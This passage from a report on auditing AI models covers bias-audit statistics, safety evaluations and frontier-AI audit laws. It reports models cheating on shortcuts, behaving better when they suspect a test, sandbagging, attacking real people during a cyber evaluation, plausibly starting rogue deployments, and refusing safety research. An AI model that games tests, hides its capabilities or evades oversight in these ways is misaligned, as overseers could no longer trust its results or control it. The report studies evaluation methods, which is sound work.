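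The bias an audit finds can also depend on how the prompts signal the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and the study measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it stood for. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals pointed to better treatment of Black users and others to worse.

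Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under four different names, and allowed ties. The models tied all four every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether they were treating the names fairly or hiding a bias because they recognised the test. When the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality, only 2% of the answers identified a fairness test.

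Rewording the prompt mostly did not change the direction of the results when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in several styles, or when Gaebler and colleagues paraphrased theirs and moved the school district to West Virginia. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no effect of wording. An auditor with limited time would probably learn more by varying the format, the group signal and the employer's context than by testing more paraphrases.

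### Seven thousand comparisons

Testing more conditions produces more false positives. With two sexes and seven ethnic categories, one hiring decision has 14 cells, one for each combination. A hundred tasks with five prompts each have 100 × 5 × 14 = 7,000 cells. Suppose an auditor compares every cell with a reference rate and flags any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if the model treated all groups identically, about 350 cells would look biased. A critic could publish those 350 as evidence of bias, and a developer could dismiss a real bias as one of them. Testing at three cut-offs and on two model versions would raise the total to 42,000 cells.

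One remedy is to test fewer tasks, chosen by how often people use the model for them and how much harm a wrong decision could do. An auditor might test the ten tasks that can deprive someone of a job, a loan or medical treatment, plus a random 20 of the other 90. That leaves 2,100 cells and about 105 false alarms, but 70 tasks go untested. The auditor also needs records of how people use the model, which the developer usually holds, so the developer gains influence over the audit's scope. Tamkin and colleagues instead had a language model propose the tasks, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the range of tasks.

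A ranking by stakes can also leave out uses that few people think of as decisions. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on labelling short biographies that differed only in the name. No hiring audit would cover this kind of labelling, although researchers may base conclusions on the labels.

A second remedy is to require stronger evidence of a difference in each cell. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the auditor of 7,000 cells would flag only differences with a p-value below about 0.0007%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but makes real biases harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 45%, an ordinary test needs about 1,600 applications per group, while a test at the corrected level needs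 about 5,700. Copying an invented application costs little, but finding real applicants or realistic applications to copy costs more.

Vohra and Ravikiran used a milder rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. If it is set at 5% and flags 200 cells, about ten may be false alarms. Corrections can change the conclusion even in much smaller studies. Gao and colleagues found ten significant racial gaps, counting the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, but two were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, only four of 34 reported results remained significant after correction.

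A hierarchical model estimates the results for all tasks together rather than separately. Tamkin and colleagues used the equation *y* = *Xβ* + *Zu* + *ε*, where *y* is the language model's tendency to answer yes, *β* holds the average effects of age, gender and race, *u* holds each task's differences from those averages, and *ε* is the remaining error. The method pulls a noisy result for one task towards the average for all of them. If one task has a gap of 10 points, the average gap is 1 point, and the task's own data get a weight of one-quarter, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25 points.

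The adjustment improves the estimate if chance produced the 10 points, but it obscures most of the problem if the model really does discriminate in that one task, such as approving organ transplants. Auditors who use this method should therefore also publish the unadjusted result for each task and retest the tasks with the most extreme results, using new data.

### Does a bias test measure bias?

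Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name says, and good statistics cannot make up for a lack of it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from data that were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

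The review covers benchmarks of every kind, so these figures don't give the failure rate for bias tests alone. Its advice still applies to them: define what is being measured, sample questions that represent it, and check that nothing else explains the score. For example, a model might score badly on a test of racial bias because it cannot follow the required answer format.

Tests that share a name should broadly agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this convergent validity and pairs it with discriminant validity, which requires a test to be distinguishable from tests of other things. The ten bias tests agreed poorly. For gender bias in occupations, the rankings of models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance.

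To check whether the models were too alike to rank, Guey and colleagues added six weaker ones. Several tests then became more internally consistent, but the tests still ranked the models differently. The researchers think it more likely that the tests measure different things than that they all measure one thing badly. The main comparison included nine models, so they can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. A city that bought the model with the best score on one bias test would have little reason to expect it to score best on another.

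Sometimes the task is flawed. *AgentFairBench* asked models whether to escalate emergency patients. A clinician who reviewed the cases rejected three of the "clear no" answers, because triage ranks patients by priority and does not turn them away. Refusals are also hard to score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every request to choose between equal candidates based on their names, which is arguably correct, but Guey and colleagues had to drop the model from the ranking. They suggest reporting refusals separately, since counting them as fair would reward a model for not answering.

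Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on carry-over in *Bias in Language Models*. They gave seven models three abstract tests of gender bias in occupations, such as working out whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises about people in the same occupations. The least biased model on the abstract tests was also the least biased in realistic use only as often as expected by chance. Results for the three realistic uses were largely uncorrelated with each other, even though all three were closely related writing tasks. The models are now old, and the study covers only one kind of bias.

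### Audit the model or each deployment?

Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own evaluation, and Gaebler and colleagues argue the same. An auditor of one employer's deployment can fix all five conditions: the task, applicants, prompt, cut-off and model version. The auditor can also include the people who act on the output and measure how it affects them, which a test of the model alone cannot do. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which people screened résumés with biased, unbiased or no AI recommendations, warns that biased recommendations limit the screeners' own agency.

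Auditing only deployments would leave large gaps, however. No auditor is likely to hear about a manager who pastes ten résumés into a chatbot. Small deployers also lack data. When about half of applicants are selected, an ordinary statistical test needs about 4,400 real applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point gap in selection rates. Five hundred small employers could share a bias that none of them could detect in their own records, and even one that found it usually couldn't fix the model.

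Tamkin and colleagues argue for testing a model before anyone builds a product on it. A developer that finds a flaw at that stage can correct it for everyone. Karvonen and Marks tried such a correction by comparing a model's average internal activity for different races and genders, then shifting that activity to the midpoint between the groups whenever the model ran. Gaps between the groups stayed below 2.5 points in every scenario they tested, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

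In the same experiments, though, an upstream auditor who ran only the simple test would have passed all four open models and missed the bias that an ordinary careers page brought out. Model audits are more useful as lists of known problems, so a clean one should never replace a deployment audit where the decision affects someone's job, credit or health.

That list would help only if the model's auditor published every task it tested, including those where it found no gap, along with the prompts, the group signals, the model version, and the size and uncertainty of each gap. A deployer's auditor could start with the tasks closest to the deployer's own and run paired tests with the deployer's real prompt and cut-off, which doesn't require a large pool of applicants. It could also use the model auditor's estimates as the starting point for a hierarchical statistical model, as long as it reported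 its own data separately.

Results from a deployer's audit also need to reach the developer and the model's auditor. If a hospital's auditor finds that an instruction produces a gap, the developer can check whether the same instruction causes problems elsewhere, and the model's auditor can add it to the next round of tests. When the developer replaces the model, the deployer has to repeat at least the paired tests, because the old results apply to a version it no longer uses.

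## What can a safety evaluation of a general-purpose model show?

A safety evaluation can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, or that it behaved badly at least once. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may have given the model too little help, run too few trials, or put it in a situation it recognised as a test.

Most safety evaluations test for severe harm, whereas bias tests compare how a model treats different groups of people. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats when a shortcut is available.

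### From threat scenario to conclusion

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well the model could attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* considers a scenario in which an attacker who already has access to a poorly defended network directs the model to attack it and lets the model work alone.

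AISI used two sets of tasks to represent that threat. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test single skills, but a real attack links many steps across several machines, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Another, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

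The next stage is elicitation, testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can write clearer instructions, supply better tools, allow more attempts or let the model work for longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each attempt at a range. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The scores are therefore a minimum, and an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

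AISI counted complete takeovers and recorded how many steps the model finished. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. If AISI had counted only takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that failed at the first step. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

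AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own once it has access. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks. The test networks had no human defenders and often lacked the security tools that real companies use, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

### Why failure proves less than success

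Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But as in red-teaming, one genuine success is enough to show that the model can take over such a network. Failures are much weaker evidence about what the model can do.

In April, Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The newer version may have been more capable, or the older one may have failed by chance. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten about 35% of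 the time.

When an auditor reports that a model could not do something, readers need to know how hard the auditor tried. A useful report includes the number of attempts, the tools, the budget, and whether performance was still rising when testing stopped. If a model failed in ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, others can check and improve on that result, but it isn't enough to show that the model lacks the capability.

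### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

More trials help, but they rule out very rare failures only slowly. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

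Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3%. If people use the chatbot for medical advice 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean trials.

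Even the 0.3% limit depends on conditions that are hard to meet. If the auditor asked 100 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always repeats its answers, the evidence is closer to 100 trials than to 1,000, and the limit is about 3%. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the 0.3% limit doubles to 0.6%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests must resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in 100 is very long, and the auditor tested only short ones. The model could give dangerous advice in every long conversation, an overall failure rate of 1%, and still pass all 1,000 trials. Bias tests have shown that the format of a question can change the result substantially. The bound is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can repeat it and share it.

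### What outside assessors reported in 2026

AISI's cyber evaluation measured capability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour, specifically whether models would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them as research assistants. The researchers tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

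The researchers used another model to play the user and simulate the computer system. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model worked alone, and whether the work would change the tested model. For example, a model might have to help make a successor less inclined to preserve itself. An automated grader flagged possible sabotage, and people then reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms.

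Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the work. The researchers caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and did not look for other ways a model could cause harm. They present the result only as some evidence against a tendency to sabotage.

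METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined what might go wrong when developers use their most capable models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used AI internally. METR studied what the models could do, how they behaved and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

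METR could hardly have reached that conclusion by testing public chatbots, because it depends on how companies use and monitor models that the public may never see. METR judged it plausible, but did not demonstrate, that these models could start a small rogue deployment. Even if they could, they might not be able to keep it running once people noticed.

METR also reviews developers' own arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the section containing this argument and some non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticism of the argument was not a finding that the risk was high.

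METR had less information to review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning but is unlikely to discover that a reported fact is wrong.

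### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can make the results unreliable if the model then behaves differently than it would in real use.

One way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues used a language model to scan the transcripts for such remarks, and people checked what it flagged. With reasoning switched on, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

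AISI returned to the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), which draws on its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

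The models and the tests both differed, so the rise from 17% to 96% does not cleanly measure a trend. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. But the increase is consistent with the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which warns that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

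Counting remarks about being tested can miss models that recognise a test but don't mention it, so some researchers ask directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked questions such as whether someone genuinely needed the output. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

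Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The scores also depend on the conversations used. Every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so drawing the real conversations from a different mix of models can change the ranking.

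More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, but a better simulation cannot hide an unusual task. Souly and colleagues simulated ordinary coding work that the models could barely tell from real use of Claude at the researchers' own institute. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, probably because the tasks themselves were unusual. Few people ask a deployed model to help change its own values. However, a model doing such work in real use might also suspect a test, and its behaviour in the test would then still be informative.

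### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

There is some early evidence that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was one task and a few days' work, and the researcher calls the results very tentative. They still show how a behavioural test could greatly understate how often a model cheats in otherwise identical work.

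Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. A model that wrongly believes this in a test could make the same mistake outside one.

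Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for conclusions about capability. Knowing that a network is a test does not by itself enable a model to break into it. But the model could use that knowledge to cheat, or it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can check an apparent success by retracing what the model did. Sandbagging is harder to detect because it can look like ordinary failure, which is another reason not to treat a failure as proof of inability.

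A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a more serious problem for evaluations of its behaviour. If in 96% of runs a model considered whether it was being evaluated, and it behaved well throughout, an auditor can report that it behaved well in those tests. To claim that it will behave equally well when it believes nobody is checking, the auditor also needs evidence that suspecting a test made no difference to its behaviour.

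### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access. Evaluation awareness strengthens their case, because an auditor may need to know whether a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it.

A model's internal activity contains some information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe scored above 0.7 in all six models, where guessing would score 0.5. That is moderate accuracy, and the probe could partly be detecting a difference in style between the two sets of prompts. The result also cannot show on its own that a model uses the distinction to decide how to act.

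In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals looked for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. A judge model found such influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

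An auditor with access to the model's internals could investigate that directly. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. An auditor could run the same scenario with such a signal at normal strength and again with it suppressed, then compare how often the model misbehaves. If the rates are similar, the clean results become more credible. A sharp rise in misbehaviour is evidence that the ordinary test was misleading, but the auditor would need to rule out other effects of altering the model's internals.

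Auditors with access to a company's records and staff can also establish which models it runs internally, what those models are allowed to do and whether anyone reviews their actions. But even with full access, 1,000 trials would be less informative than 30 million.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could detect any significant deception.

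| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | How the company handles risk more broadly, with some reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
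| AAL-3 | Little | How the company handles risk across all relevant systems and processes, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal significant deception | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for developers of advanced models in general. The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the company's safety. An AAL-2 audit that finds serious problems therefore provides stronger evidence than an AAL-1 audit that finds none, even though its findings are worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* looks closer to AAL-2 than its October review does, because for the report METR examined internal models and how companies used them, while the review covered a single document from one developer.

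The assurance scale mostly addresses what a company might hide. An honest company can still hand over a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, so auditors should report evaluation awareness separately from the assurance level.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

An evaluation covers only the version tested, so AISI's April finding on Cooling Tower held for about a month. METR posted its review of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview. The review was still useful as a criticism of the reasoning, but it did not cover Anthropic's strongest model.

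Capabilities also grow quickly. According to AISI, METR's results imply that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human would take, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the newest models can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as the models in a six-month-old report could. Behaviour can change even faster. The researcher who tested Fable 5.2 had published a post about models that kept cheating when it was obvious that they were in a test, and four days later Fable 5.2 became an exception.

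Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would re-examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company is run, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes in between.

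Repeating the tests takes time and computing power, and evaluators are short of both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid releases and soaring computing costs are putting them under pressure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two evaluation reports on individual models for 2026, one in June and one in September. Ten full-length attempts at one of AISI's cyber ranges can use a billion tokens, and a new version of the model may mean repeating all ten.

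## What do laws and public pledges require of auditors?

Illinois is the only US state that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to commission an independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer followed the law and its own safety rules, but might never test a model. California and New York require developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. The European Union asks for outside testing of the models themselves, with exceptions. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House to bring in external auditors, but nobody can enforce that promise.

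### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026).

The Act applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit, meaning a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a frontier model but earned $400 million would have to publish a short report on each new model, but would not need an audit. The Act does not cover companies that only build products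 on someone else's model.

The audited rules cover catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore doesn't cover biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice to individual patients, however many people they affect.

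A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have set a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The audit requirement in that standard comes only from Illinois. The Illinois Act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago could not pass its own audit law for them the way New York City did for hiring software.

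### What the auditor must conclude

From 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, meaning its documented rules for finding and managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model's abilities could be dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The Act lets the company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards, but requires it to comply with its framework.

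The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. Section 10 also requires developers to provide a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The mandatory audit does not directly cover the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours or the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which are both outside Section 10. The omission of incident reporting is odd because Illinois may let developers comply through an equivalent federal law instead, and the Act says such a law must require audits of incident reporting.

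The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain them and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

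Readers would learn much more about how an auditor worked from these disclosures than from most New York City bias audits. The auditor's conclusion is less certain, because the Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run six tests before every release, but runs five on time and one a week late. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether that is a material deviation.

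### Who can be the auditor

Illinois does not license or approve auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. An evaluation nonprofit already has the specialists, but might have to show that it can also examine a company's internal controls.

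The developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A bonus for a clean report would therefore be illegal, but it would not obviously be illegal to hire a different auditor the next year because the first was too critical.

The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to the developer, or a member of the audit team from later taking a job there. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it, which helps readers but does not remove the conflicts. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court might decide that a large consulting contract is one.

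### What the auditor can see and what the public can read

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and demand confidentiality. Some of these rules are sensible for documents that describe how to break a model's safeguards. But an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

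"Materials" clearly includes documents. The Act does not mention access to the model, its weights or the staff, so an auditor who wants to run tests or interview engineers would have to argue that this access is necessary too.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

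The enrolled text, the version that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor, requires the developer to send a redacted copy of the report to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Both offices can also get access on request, but again "with redactions". Law firms differ on whether the state receives the full report, probably because a later section exempts any unredacted version in the state's possession from public records requests. That exemption would apply if a developer volunteered the full report or the state obtained it in a lawsuit, but it does not require anyone to hand it over.

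The Act's enforcers may therefore see no more of the audit than the public does. If a developer removed an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret, the Attorney General would have to challenge the redaction without having read the finding. But the developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist.

### Penalties

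A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. Publicity from a lawsuit would probably harm them more than the penalty.

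The Act sets no penalty for careless or dishonest auditors, who could be held accountable only under other laws or by a professional body. It does not require auditors to warn the state about dangers they discover, or developers to act on the auditors' recommendations.

The conduct described in a negative audit may violate the Act, though the negative audit itself does not. An auditor who reports that the developer broke its framework gives the Attorney General a starting point for a case, so the developer has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds little and to write a framework that is hard to break. For example, "We will conduct appropriate testing" is harder to check than "We will test for biological risks using these three methods before every release." The Act limits this a little by requiring the developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within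 30 days.

### What a clean Illinois audit would leave unknown

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to ask each new model 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. One model scores 58%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor who confirms the score and the date can properly report that the developer complied.

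A reader would still not know whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The test questions may have been poor, the threshold too high, or the score lower than the model's real ability, and none of these violates the framework unless the framework addresses it. Conversely, a developer with a harmless model could receive a bad report for publishing a document late.

The Act does not stop an auditor from testing the model, and checking internal controls properly might involve some testing. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If the company promises outside evaluations in the framework, the auditor has to check that they happened, but the Act does not specify how many there must be or what they must cover.

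A yearly report also often describes how a company handled models it has since replaced, so readers learn more about the company's habits than about its current models.

### Why accounts of New York's law disagree

New York's governor signed a law with an audit requirement in December 2025, and the legislature removed the requirement three months later. Articles written before the removal therefore describe an earlier version of the law.

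The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the earlier text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and replaced it with one that requires no audit. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. The earlier text would have required large developers to have an annual independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reported. The JD Supra article also warned that planned amendments might change or remove this requirement.

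Under the amended law, a large developer must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, though it could lawfully report that none did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment also deleted a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of the remaining rules concern what companies must write down, disclose and follow, rather than the safety of the model itself.

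The change aligned New York's law with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also has no audit mandate. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's own AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits.

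The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July, would restore the requirement by making large developers engage a third-party verifier every year. It would also close several gaps in the Illinois Act. The verifier would have to report where a framework is too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were proper, and whether the developer's public statements conflict with the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the unredacted report.

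From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could withdraw accreditation. It could also bar a verifier's employees from joining a developer for a period afterwards. The public would see less than in Illinois. It would get only a summary, because the bill exempts the report itself from public records requests and does not require the developer to publish it.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code of practice

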